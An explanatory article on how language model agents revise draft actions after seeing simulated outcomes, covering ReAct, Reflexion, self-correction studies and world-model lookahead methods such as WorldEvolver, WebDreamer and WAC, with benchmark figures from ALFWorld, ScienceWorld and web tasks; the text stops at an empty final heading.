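# How language models revise planned actions after seeing their simulated outcomes, and when this helps or fails

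## Acting, observing and revising: the basic ideas

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses actions in an environment such as a website, a computer terminal, a game or a simulated house. The program sends the model a description of the task and of everything that has happened so far, and the model returns an action written as text. The environment carries out the action and returns new text, which the program adds to the description before it requests the next action. This cycle repeats until the agent completes the task or reaches its step limit.

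Before acting, some agents propose an action, read a description of its simulated outcome, and then either take the action or replace it. The description may come from an exact copy of the environment, a second model trained to predict outcomes, or the model that proposed the action. Whether this step improves the agent's choices is an empirical question, and models can be good at one part of it and bad at another.

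### A household example

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated household that researchers still use to test such agents. In its text version, the agent reads short descriptions of what lies on a table or in a drawer and answers with commands such as "go to", "take", "open" or "heat". The six types of task include finding an object and examining it under a lamp. The agent sees only its present location and the effect of its last command, so it has to search for everything else or remember it. When a command fails or changes nothing, the environment returns "Nothing happens." without giving a reason.

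Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, describe a decision in this household that makes a good running example. The agent has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. It stands at a bin, garbagecan 1, where it has just seen cd 1. The best action is to take the CD, which the agent can then carry to the lamp. Suppose that the model proposes "go to garbagecan 1" instead. The agent is already there, and the environment would return "Nothing happens." (In Chen and Chen's experiment this move was one of several options that a small model scored, and the model's own forecast of it, an arrival that reveals the CD, made the useless move look like the best one.)

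*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) includes a prompt in which an agent must look at a pillow under a desk lamp. The agent has tried "go to desk 1" twice, has read "Nothing happens." both times, and is about to try again. The prompt still lists this move as permitted, so the two failures are the main clue to what would happen on a third attempt.

### States, actions and outcomes

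A state is the full condition of the environment at one moment: where the agent stands, what it holds, where every object lies. An observation is the part of the state that the agent gets to read. An action is a command that may change the state, and the transition function is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. In one line:

s′ = T(s, a)  and  ŝ′ = M(s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, T is the transition function of the real environment, and s′ is the true next state. M is anything that stands in for T, and ŝ′ is the next state M predicts. In ALFWorld, T consists of explicit rules written in PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Nobody has such rules for the open web, so M has to be a guess. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict outcomes as text, stresses that M's role is counterfactual,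 meaning that M predicts how the state would change if the agent took the action.

The model that chooses actions has no direct access to the state s. It works from the context, which is the running record of observations and actions. In a text environment, the "true next state" therefore means the observation that the agent would read next. In the CD example, "go to garbagecan 1" is useless because of the agent's own position, which is in the record, though perhaps several lines back.

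A draft action is the action a model proposes before it has seen any outcome. Candidate actions are the actions it compares before executing one. A simulator is anything that returns a next state without acting in the real environment. A world model is a simulator that is itself a learned or prompted model. If the same model then chooses the action, the next state it returned is a self-written prediction. Lookahead means consulting the next states of one or more actions before executing any. Executability is whether an action takes effect at all in the current state, which the move to the bin does not.

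Researchers score agents in two ways. Decision accuracy is the share of individual choices in which the agent picks the best available action, and success rate is the share of tasks it completes. An agent can score well on one and poorly on the other, since it may waste a dozen steps and still complete the task, or choose well at nearly every step and fail because of one critical mistake.

### What people mean by self-correction

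The word self-correction covers procedures that have little in common except that an answer may change.

A model can review its draft without new evidence. When someone asks it to check the draft, it rereads the same record and might notice, for example, that it already stands at garbagecan 1. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this intrinsic self-correction, meaning self-correction without outside information, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

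When a model revises an action before executing it, it can read a simulated outcome without changing the real environment. For example, a simulator takes "go to garbagecan 1" and returns "Nothing happens." The real house stays as it was, and the agent has not used a step. If the simulator is exact, this output is evidence that the model may not have had. A prediction the model writes itself falls between review and observing the real outcome. It adds new text to the prompt, but the same model wrote it from the same record, so the information it provides is closer to that of review.

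Recovery after failure comes last in time. The agent has executed the move, seen the result, and must now do something else. It knows for certain what the move did, but only because it made the move. In a game, the failed move uses up one step, but deleting a file or sending a message may be impossible to undo.

### ReAct and Reflexion

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely copied form of the loop of acting and reading, in which the model writes "thoughts" as well as commands. Only the commands go to the environment. The thoughts stay in the prompt, where the model rereads them at later steps, so they can hold a plan or a reminder of which cupboards were empty. With two worked examples in the prompt, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, solved 71% of 134 unseen ALFWorld games using the best ReAct prompt, compared with 45% using the best prompt with commands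 alone.

Yao and colleagues also tried a version in which the thoughts mostly restated the current subgoal and the feedback from the environment. This version reached 53% with its best prompt and often misjudged whether a subgoal was finished. Observations in the prompt were evidently not enough without a plan to compare them with. The cause of ReAct's gains is disputed, however. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes them to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions.

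In ReAct's question-answering runs, the model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and failed to leave the loop, a weakness directly relevant to the CD example. Shridhar and colleagues had already seen a smaller, specially trained agent do much the same in ALFWorld. Failure messages there contain no useful detail, so an agent that always picks its most likely command tends to issue the wrong one again.

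*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a critique after a failed run. The model reads the record of the run, writes a short note on what it should have done, and stores the note. The environment then resets, and the agent tries the same task again with up to three notes in its prompt. In ALFWorld, a simple rule triggered the critique when the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions in one run. Over twelve trials the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks, while ReAct with resets but no notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. The 130 includes tasks solved in any trial, so it is not comparable with ReAct's 71% in a single run. The method works only in environments that can be reset.

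### Can a model improve by review alone?

ReAct and Reflexion both use feedback from the environment. Huang and colleagues tested models without it. They asked a model a question, told it to look for problems in its answer, and then had it answer again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% after two reviews, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test in which the wrong options often look relevant, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one. The GPT-4 scores are based on 200 questions, so its first drop amounts to only eight answers, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy.

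Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues found that in several of them the experimenters had used the correct answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so the model could not go on to spoil a right answer. GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K when it was stopped this way. Otherwise the model had to judge its own correctness, and they thought it lacked this ability. They counted Reflexion's question-answering experiments among the affected results, but its ALFWorld runs relied on the repetition rule instead. Huang and colleagues advised using outside feedback wherever it is available, such as the result of running a program, a search engine, a calculator or a trained verifier.

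This older result is the baseline for judging outcome feedback. If review alone achieves nothing, any improvement after a model sees an outcome must be due to the outcome. Work from 2026 keeps part of that baseline and revises the rest.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest exception. It tested five models with and without a review pass on different kinds of tasks. One was SAT, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding such an assignment is hard, but checking one only takes substitution. Review raised every model's score on SAT, including Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. It turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems.

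Elsewhere the gains were smaller and less even. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 35.0% to 34.5%. The review turned 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong, more than a third of those the model had right, and corrected almost as many. The breakage rate is the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong, and the correction rate is the share of wrong drafts that it makes right. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result. Across the BBEH subtasks, the average gain rose with how easily an answer can be checked (a rank correlation of 0.65) and with how much reasoning the task demands (0.54). Other language models supplied those two ratings, so the correlations are only suggestive.

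Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, reach a conclusion closer to that of Huang and colleagues. They gave people and five models from 2024 and early 2025 the same chance to revise their answers. On a multiple-choice mathematics task, the models' accuracy barely changed, and their second answers were statistically similar to fresh attempts. All five models got worse at guessing the star rating behind a film review. People improved on both tasks. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern as the other models. Part of the loss on the film ratings came from a prompt that asked the reviser to agree or disagree, and a neutral prompt reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. Tao and colleagues conclude that a model gains no information about the right answer by rereading its own.

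Reviewing an answer probably helps so much on SAT because the second pass adds computation, even though it adds no information. The formula already determines which values work, so the model can use the second pass to do the checking it skipped in the first. The text of a film review doesn't determine its star rating in this way, so the model has nothing to check its guess against. Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing an answer with sampling several answers using the same amount of computation, a comparison that Huang and colleagues had urged, so some of the smaller gains may come only from the extra try.

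The widest survey of models, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had mixed results. Reviewing their own answers lowered the models' accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, but its first score was only 17.4%. Huang and colleagues had warned that a poor first prompt can make review look effective, and the low first score suggests that this may have happened here.

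So it is no longer true that models can never correct themselves without help, though the reason behind that claim largely still holds. This suggests that the agent at the bin could catch its useless move by carefully reviewing the record, which shows its position, but could not learn from it whether a closed drawer contains a second CD.

### Four abilities

A simulated outcome can improve an action only if four things go right, and a model may manage only some of them.

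The agent has to know the action's outcome, either because the model can work out that "go to garbagecan 1" does nothing or because a simulator returns that result.

The agent then has to compare the outcome with the goal. "Nothing happens." is easy to interpret, but whether arriving at a shelf is good news depends on the goal involving the CD and the lamp. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) reports that agents misjudge their own work even after concrete feedback from the environment, with underconfidence rates above 44% in multi-turn tasks.

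The model then decides whether to change the draft. In Tao and colleagues' mathematics task, the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly tell which answers were wrong. On the film ratings, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.6, so they could barely tell.

Finally, the model has to produce a better action, which it may fail to do even when it correctly judges the draft to be bad. Tao and colleagues gave five models four-option questions and told each model only whether its answer was right or wrong. Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large then corrected about 17% of their wrong answers, while guessing at random among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five, corrected 41%. Household tasks offer more ways to go wrong. The prompt with the pillow lists thirteen permitted actions, so a model that learns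 one of them fails still has twelve to choose from.

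## The revision loop step by step

The simplest revision loop works on one draft action at a time and has five steps. The sample prompts below use the CD example. Prompts in working systems also contain the full record, the permitted commands and instructions for formatting the reply.

1. Draft. The model proposes an action. Sample prompt: "Your task is to look at the CD under the desk lamp. You are at garbagecan 1 and see cd 1. Write your next command."
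2. Simulate. A simulator returns the next state for that action. If the simulator is a language model, it needs a prompt as well: "The agent is at garbagecan 1 and sees cd 1. Its next command is 'go to garbagecan 1'. Write the text that the house would return."
3. Compare. The model judges the outcome against the goal: "The task is to look at the CD under the desk lamp. The command 'go to garbagecan 1' would return 'Nothing happens.' Does this bring the task closer to completion? Give one reason."
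4. Keep or revise. The model repeats its draft or replaces it: "Your draft was 'go to garbagecan 1'. It would return 'Nothing happens.', which does not help. Write a better command, or repeat the draft if you know of none."
5. Execute. This step needs no prompt. The program sends the final command, say "take cd 1 from garbagecan 1", to the environment.

With h for the record and π for the model's way of choosing an action, the loop reads:

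a₀ ~ π(· | h)   ŝ′ = M(s, a₀)   a₁ ~ π(· | h, a₀, ŝ′)

The sign "~" means the model generates the action on the left from the information after the bar. The agent executes a₁, which may be the same as a₀.

A designer can merge steps 3 and 4, so that the model reads the outcome and immediately writes its next action, which may be the same as the draft. Merging saves a model call but makes failures harder to diagnose. If the model proposes the useless move again, nobody can tell whether it misread the outcome or had no better idea.

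### Revising one draft in WorldEvolver

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a merged loop of this kind. One language model both chooses the actions and predicts their outcomes. Its weights stay fixed, and only the text in its prompts changes. WorldEvolver stores every real transition (an action and the observations before and after it) and adds relevant ones to the prompt when the model predicts an outcome.

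After the model drafts an action, WorldEvolver retrieves the five stored transitions whose actions have the highest Jaccard similarity to it, which is the number of words two actions share divided by the number of distinct words in both. For the draft "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1", the stored action "take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1" shares four of seven distinct words and scores 0.57, while "go to garbagecan 1" shares two of eight and scores 0.25. Zhang and colleagues report this case as a failure. The stored pickup had succeeded and the model predicted another success, but the environment returned "Nothing happens." The score compares only the words of the commands, so it does not reflect differences in circumstances, such as hands that are already full.

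The prediction prompt also contains general rules that the model wrote after earlier wrong predictions, for example that examining an object does not move it. The model then uses the task, the current observation, the draft, the rules and the five transitions to write the observation it expects.

Next comes a filter. Zhang and colleagues added it because inaccurate forecasts had made the agent's actions worse in a preliminary test. It uses the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) of its own forecast. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the confidence score is their geometric mean:

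q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) = exp[(1/n) Σ log pᵢ]

The n-th root keeps a long forecast from scoring low merely because it has more tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give q ≈ 0.96. The agent receives the forecast only if q reaches a threshold τ.

A score of 0.96 would fall far below the threshold, since thresholds near 0.99999 worked well. They have to be that high because the model's confidence scores are much too high for its accuracy. In ALFWorld, its average confidence was 0.991, while the average word overlap between forecast and real observation (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) was 0.765. In ScienceWorld, a text-based laboratory for simple experiments, the figures were 0.977 and 0.607. The score is therefore useless as a probability of being right, and only moderately useful for ranking forecasts. The more confident forecast was also the more accurate one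 in about 66% of comparable pairs in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld, compared with 50% for guessing.

The filter also blocks fewer forecasts than its threshold suggests. In one configuration, the agent saw a forecast on 17,867 steps in ALFWorld. There were at most 20,100 steps in total (five trials of 134 tasks, with up to 30 steps per task), so the filter blocked at most 11% of forecasts. The same calculation gives at most 19% for ScienceWorld.

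The model then chooses an action again. If the filter blocks the forecast, the model receives the same prompt as before and should keep its draft action, because Zhang and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks its most likely token. If the agent sees a forecast, it may choose a different action. If it does, WorldEvolver also predicts the new action's outcome, but the agent never sees this prediction. WorldEvolver executes the action, compares the prediction with the actual outcome, and asks the model to turn any mismatch into a rule.

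### Does the second prompt contain the draft?

In the loop at the start of this section, the model sees its draft and the outcome together when it revises. It is not clear that this happens in WorldEvolver. Zhang and colleagues write the second choice as

a₁ ~ π(· | h, F)

where F is the forecast, or nothing if the filter blocked it. The record h ends with the latest real observation, so by this formula the draft is missing. In an appendix they write that the forecast joins the agent's interaction history and that the agent may use it to revise its draft, which could mean that the draft is there as well. They print the agent's ordinary prompt, which has no place for a draft or a forecast, but no prompt for revision.

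Showing the model its draft along with the forecast matters most when the draft is bad. A forecast such as "You pick up the cd 1 from the garbagecan 1." reveals which action it belongs to, but "Nothing happens." does not. Without the draft, this line indicates only that some action would fail, not which one. The model might even treat it as the result of its last real action.

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to revise draft actions. The model receives the current state, the draft and the predicted state, and returns a replacement action and the probability that the draft needs replacing. A gate then executes either the replacement or the draft. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested a prompt-only version, in which a model imagines the outcome of one action and then makes its final choice. This version raised GPT-5.4's average score over four benchmarks from 67.8% to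 70.8%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 12.3% to 15.9%.

In WorldEvolver, the small open-weight model Gemma-4-26B-A4B changed its draft action on 5.3% to 16.7% of the steps where it saw a forecast. Without a count of how many drafts were wrong, we can't tell whether it kept most of them because they were good or because it could not use the forecasts.

### What WorldEvolver gained

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks. They gave each task five trials and counted it as solved if any trial succeeded. They used two kinds of agent, ReAct and a variant called ReflAct, in which the model describes its situation relative to the goal before it acts. The table gives success rates in percent. Its last column gives the difference between filtered forecasts and no forecasts as a number of tasks.

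| Environment | Agent | Model | No forecasts | Unfiltered | Filtered | Tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | ReAct | Gemma-4-26B | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 | +3 |
| ALFWorld | ReflAct | Gemma-4-26B | 26.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 | +2 |
| ALFWorld | ReAct | GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3 | 43.3 | 50.7 | +2 |
| ALFWorld | ReflAct | GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 | −4 |
| ScienceWorld | ReAct | Gemma-4-26B | 44.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 | +7 |
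| ScienceWorld | ReflAct | Gemma-4-26B | 42.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 | +7 |
| ScienceWorld | ReAct | GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.3 | −2 |
| ScienceWorld | ReflAct | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 | +3 |

(The "unfiltered" column is the variant without selective foresight, the name Zhang and colleagues give to the filter. The number of world-model calls per step in those runs implies that the agent still changed some drafts, so it must still have seen forecasts.)

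Filtered forecasts helped in six of the eight settings, for a net gain of 18 tasks out of 896. Unfiltered forecasts led to a net loss of 9 tasks, mostly with GPT-5.4-mini in ALFWorld. The filter therefore seems to matter more than the forecasts. This is surprising because the filter blocks so little, and chance may explain part of the difference. Even the gains of seven tasks are uncertain. For the ReAct agent in ScienceWorld, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 34% to 56% without forecasts and from 42% to 62% with them.

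Counting the best of five trials also favours a system with a growing memory. On the first trial alone, the ReAct agent with Gemma solved fewer ALFWorld tasks with filtered forecasts (19.4%) than without forecasts (22.4%). In ScienceWorld, its first-trial rate rose from 28.9% without forecasts to 36.7% with filtered ones.

Better predictions improved task success surprisingly little. When Zhang and colleagues removed the stored transitions, the share of exactly correct forecasts in ALFWorld fell from 52.9% to 7.5% with Gemma, and when they removed the rules, it fell to 47.2%. They measured only prediction in these two ablations. In a further test, clearing the whole memory before each run cut exactly correct forecasts in ScienceWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%, but clearing it before each task lowered best-of-five success there by only 1.1 points. This is partly because memory still built up over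 the five trials of a task, and partly because a wrong forecast does harm only if it changes the action and the agent cannot recover afterwards.

WorldEvolver did less well when another group tested it. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran it on the same tasks as a baseline for their own method, and it did worse than plain ReAct in four of six settings. With GPT-5.4-mini in ALFWorld, it solved 30.6% of tasks in five trials, against 48.5% for ReAct. The ReAct figure nearly matches the one in the table above, so the two groups' results differ on WorldEvolver itself. They also differ on Imagine-then-Plan, an earlier lookahead method, which solved 38.8% of these tasks in the adapted form that Zhang and colleagues ran and 81.3% in the test by Lu and colleagues. Prompting and setup details evidently matter a great deal in these loops, so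 small differences between published methods are not very reliable.

### Choosing among several candidates

An agent that revises a single draft can reject a bad action, but it cannot compare alternatives. Suppose it now holds the CD and drafts "go to shelf 1", and the forecast has it arriving at a shelf with a vase on it. This outcome looks poor only when compared with the forecast for "go to desk 1", where the lamp is, and the agent has no such forecast. It also doesn't see a forecast for the action it switches to. WorldEvolver predicts the outcome of a changed action only to update its memory, so a revision can replace a harmless draft with a harmful action without any check.

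*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a system that compares several actions on a website before executing one, because some actions, such as placing an order, cannot be undone. WebDreamer samples candidate actions from a language model and uses a filtering prompt to remove those that are clearly irrelevant. (The paper calls this step self-refinement, although it doesn't rewrite any candidates.) A world model, GPT-4o in the main version, then describes how the page would change after each remaining action. WebDreamer uses a scoring prompt to rate each predicted outcome several times, giving 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong. It executes the action with the highest average rating.

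WebDreamer solved 23.6% of the 233 tasks in VisualWebArena, which uses copies of a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. An agent that acts without lookahead solved 17.6%, or about 14 fewer tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, WebDreamer solved 11 more tasks out of 100. An agent that searched by actually visiting pages, and reset the site to go back, solved 26.2% of the VisualWebArena tasks. But it took about 749 seconds per classifieds task, compared with 184 for WebDreamer, and it could not have reset a live site.

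Gu and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts themselves were responsible by removing the simulation and having the scoring model rate the candidate actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this helped only a little and fell well short of the full system, so the predicted outcomes added something beyond a second review of the options, even though a language model had written them. Forecasting two or three steps ahead led to lower success than forecasting one, because the model began to generate convenient actions that the predicted page did not offer, until every path looked promising.

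The scoring scale is coarse. Early in a long task, almost any sensible action is on the right track but none completes it, so several candidates can tie at 0.5. Averaging repeated ratings breaks these ties only if the ratings vary.

### When every candidate is bad

The choosing step can also fail, because the agent can only choose among the actions the model proposed. Suppose the model at the bin proposes "go to garbagecan 1", "open garbagecan 1", "examine garbagecan 1" and "go to shelf 1", but leaves out the command that takes the CD. Even with a perfect simulator and correct scores, the agent would still execute one of these four.

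*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a system called WAC. Much like WebDreamer, WAC samples candidate actions, simulates each one and has a judge model score the outcomes. The judge gives 0 for an outcome that fails the task, 0.5 for partial completion and 1 for success, and writes a reason for each score. If at least one candidate scores at least 0.4, WAC executes the best one. Otherwise, the model that proposed the actions receives the rejected ones with the judge's reasons and proposes new ones. The three best earlier candidates remain eligible.

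The judge scores each candidate three times. If WAC averages these scores as WebDreamer does, an action rated 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.33 and fails, while one rated 0.5 all three times passes. WAC has up to three rounds of refinement to find a better action, then executes the highest-scoring one it has found, even if its score is below the threshold.

The reasons make revision more than resampling. A score of 0 indicates that the model should try a different action, and a reason such as "the agent is already at the bin" also shows what a better action has to avoid.

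The measured gains are very small. On the 233 VisualWebArena tasks, WAC solved 24.5% and WebDreamer, which Shen and colleagues reran with the same model, solved 22.7%. This gain of 1.8 points is a difference of four tasks, 57 against 53. On the full set of 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, the gain of 1.3 points, from 14.7% to 16.0%, is also four tasks, 48 against 44. Both gains are smaller than the standard error of a single result, which is about 2.8 points on the first benchmark and 2.1 on the second. The models also ran at temperature 1, so a second run would give somewhat different numbers. WebDreamer did no better than ReAct on VisualWebArena, since both solved 22.7%, so it is unclear how much of its original gain with GPT-4o carries over to Qwen3-VL-Plus, the model in this test.

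The ablation covers only the 56 classifieds tasks. ReAct solved 17 of them, WebDreamer 18, and WebDreamer with the feedback loop 19. The full WAC system, in which the world model also advises the action model before it proposes actions, solved 20. The feedback loop may well help, and WAC also came out slightly ahead with two other models, but a gain of one task per component is too small to establish that.

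In one variant, Shen and colleagues let WAC start from a single proposal, so that it could reach other actions only through feedback. It again solved 20 of the 56 tasks. On this small sample, giving reasons for rejecting one draft helped as much as generating several drafts. The variant is close to the single-draft loop, except that WAC simulates and scores the replacement before executing it.

### Weighing predicted outcomes

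Lu and colleagues leave the final decision to a further call to the model. Their method, World Model Predictive Paths, borrows from a control technique in robotics that samples many possible trajectories and gives more weight to the cheaper ones. The paths here are only one step long. The model proposes up to eight actions, a world model predicts the next observation for each, and an evaluator reads all the predictions together and gives every action a cost C between 0 and 100. The method then turns the costs of the N candidates into weights:

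wₖ = exp(−Cₖ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Cⱼ/λ)

λ controls how strongly the weights favour low-cost actions. Lu and colleagues set it to 10. If four actions have costs of 10, 20, 40 and 90, their weights are then about 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 and almost 0. At λ = 50, the weights would be more even, at about 0.39, 0.32, 0.21 and 0.08. Raising λ from 10 to 50 lowered first-trial success in ALFWorld from 65.7% to 53.7%.

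The method cannot average text actions such as "take cd 1" and "go to shelf 1", so it uses a final prompt, the controller, that lists the candidates with their forecasts and weights. The model then either picks one or writes a new action. Gemma-4-26B picked the candidate with the highest weight in 78% to 84% of decisions and wrote a new action in 1.6% to 6.0%. The prompt allows a new action only if its object names come from real observations, which keeps the agent from trying to use an object that appears only in a forecast.

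So this agent can both compare actions and go outside the candidate set. But the weights don't determine when it should go outside, because they depend only on differences in cost. On a longer scale, four actions with costs of 60, 70, 90 and 140 would get the same weights as before, and four equally bad actions would each get 0.25. The controller has to recognize from the forecasts that all the candidates are bad, whereas WAC's fixed threshold would detect this.

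Lu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the executed action can be, on average, than the best one available:

extra cost ≤ selection gap + coverage gap + 2ε + λ log N

The coverage gap is the difference in true cost between the best candidate and the best available action. If the best candidate has a cost of 40 and the best available action, which was never proposed, has a cost of 10, the gap is 30, and neither better forecasts nor better weights can reduce it. The selection gap is the cost of the controller's choice minus the weighted average cost of the candidates, and it can be negative if the controller writes a better action of its own. ε is the largest error in any predicted cost. With eight candidates and λ = 10, the last term alone is about 21 points on a scale of 100, so the bound is too loose to predict performance and is more useful as a list of what can go wrong.

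Compared with ReAct, the method raised first-trial success in ALFWorld from 20.1% to 65.7% with Gemma-4-26B, from 14.9% to 28.4% with Qwen3.5-9B, and from 38.8% to 64.9% with GPT-5.4-mini. In ScienceWorld, it rose from 31.1% to 46.7% with Gemma and from 52.2% to 56.7% with GPT-5.4-mini, but fell from 34.4% to 32.2% with Qwen.

Comparing candidates explains little of this result. With only one candidate per step, the Gemma agent solved 60.4% of the ALFWorld tasks and 43.3% of the ScienceWorld tasks on the first trial, and it did no better on average with two or four. Memory does not explain most of it either, because the version with eight candidates and no memory still reached 56.7% in ALFWorld. The one-candidate version revises a single draft, with the draft and its forecast both in the final prompt. WorldEvolver reached 16.4% in the same test. The difference may not be due to the visible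 draft, because Lu and colleagues also rewrote the prompts substantially, added a separate reasoning call before the proposal and gave the agent lessons from earlier steps. Isolating the draft's effect would require a test that adds or removes only the draft.

### Counting model calls

A plain agent calls the model once per step. The counts below include every model call needed to choose one action, except memory updates. Each sampled answer counts as one call. The counts apply when the filters keep all four candidates.

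| Procedure | Calls | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One revised draft, WorldEvolver | 1 draft, 1 forecast, 1 final choice | 3 |
| Four candidates, World Model Predictive Paths | 2 for proposals, 4 forecasts, 1 joint scoring, 1 final choice | 8 |
| Four candidates, WebDreamer with one rating each | 4 proposals, 1 filter, 4 forecasts, 4 ratings | 13 |
| Four candidates, WAC with three ratings each and no extra round | 1 decision on whether to seek advice, 4 proposals, 1 filter, 4 forecasts, 12 ratings | 22 |

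WorldEvolver makes a fourth call when the action changes, to predict the new outcome for its memory. WAC makes one more call if it gets advice from the world model, and each further round with four new candidates adds at least 20 calls. Scoring the candidates jointly, as World Model Predictive Paths does, takes fewer calls and lets the evaluator compare them. An exact simulator would eliminate every forecast call in the table, leaving two calls for the revised draft and four for World Model Predictive Paths.

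Measured times roughly follow these counts. On the same hardware, Lu and colleagues measured 0.51 seconds per step for ReAct, 1.33 for WorldEvolver and 6.72 for their own method, which makes 12 calls per decision when it uses all eight candidates. WebDreamer took only two to three times as long per task as the agent without lookahead, probably because both agents spend time loading pages and some of WebDreamer's calls can run in parallel.

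For World Model Predictive Paths, going from one candidate to eight raises the number of calls from 5 to 12. With eight candidates, the Gemma agent solved seven more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks on the first trial and three more of the 90 in ScienceWorld.

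## Where the next state comes from and how accurate it is

Most environments do not come with an exact simulator. To get the next state, a designer can run a copy of the environment, write a program that imitates its rules, train a language model on recorded transitions, or ask a language model what would happen.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
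| Copy of the environment | The full state and an action | The true next state | Building the copy and resetting it | Only through chance, other people's actions, or differences from the original |
| Program | The state as a list of objects, and an action | The next list of objects | Recording transitions and writing the code; running it is cheap | A missing or wrong rule, which fails the same way every time |
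| Trained language model | The record and an action | An observation, or a description of the change | Thousands of recorded runs, training, and a model call per forecast | Actions unlike those in the training data, and facts missing from the record |
| Prompted language model | Instructions, the record, an action and perhaps examples | The same | A model call per forecast | Plausible guesses that do not fit this particular environment |

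### Copies of the environment

An exact copy of a small environment such as ALFWorld never gives a wrong forecast. Websites are harder to copy, and searching even a copy is slow, as in the comparison with WebDreamer, because the agent has to repeat all its earlier actions whenever it returns to a previous page. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also compared a searching agent with one that only predicts pages, using WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. The searching agent took about 748 seconds per task and the predicting agent 140. Searching actual pages raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2%, and predicting pages raised it from 12.8% to 16.6%, so prediction gave most of the improvement in about a fifth of the time.

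Even perfect knowledge of the rules is not enough to predict the next state when other people act at the same time. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 33,279 recorded games in a rules engine, which reproduced every board in 99.7% of them. But the engine needs everyone's orders, and a player choosing a move knows only their own.

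### World models written as code

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, had a language model write simulators for four Atari games. They turned each game state into a list of objects with positions and other attributes, and recorded how the list changed after each action. Most of these transitions show the player only walking, so a scoring rule picked out those with rarer events, such as a collision or an object disappearing. The model received these transitions and a file describing the objects, permitted actions and level layout. It then wrote a Python program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Dong and colleagues kept the version that best predicted transitions the model had not been given.

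During play, the program predicts the result of every available action, and a language model picks one. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game with ladders, ropes and a patrolling skull, the program predicted the player's position after the chosen action to the exact pixel 48.7% of the time. The figure for PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small rules, was 0.3%. With the new program, the agent reached five of the game's eight subgoals. Both methods used the same language model planner because PoE-World's own planner was too slow to finish, so the comparison covers only their predictions.

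A preview that is wrong by one pixel counts as a failure here, so some of the failed previews may still have been useful. A program also repeats its mistakes. If it lacks a rule for hands that are already full, it will predict a successful pickup every time. A person can read the code and add the missing rule, but automating this repair was less successful. Dong and colleagues gave the language model the failed predictions and asked it to rewrite the program, but the results improved only sometimes, and they dropped the step.

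### Asking a language model

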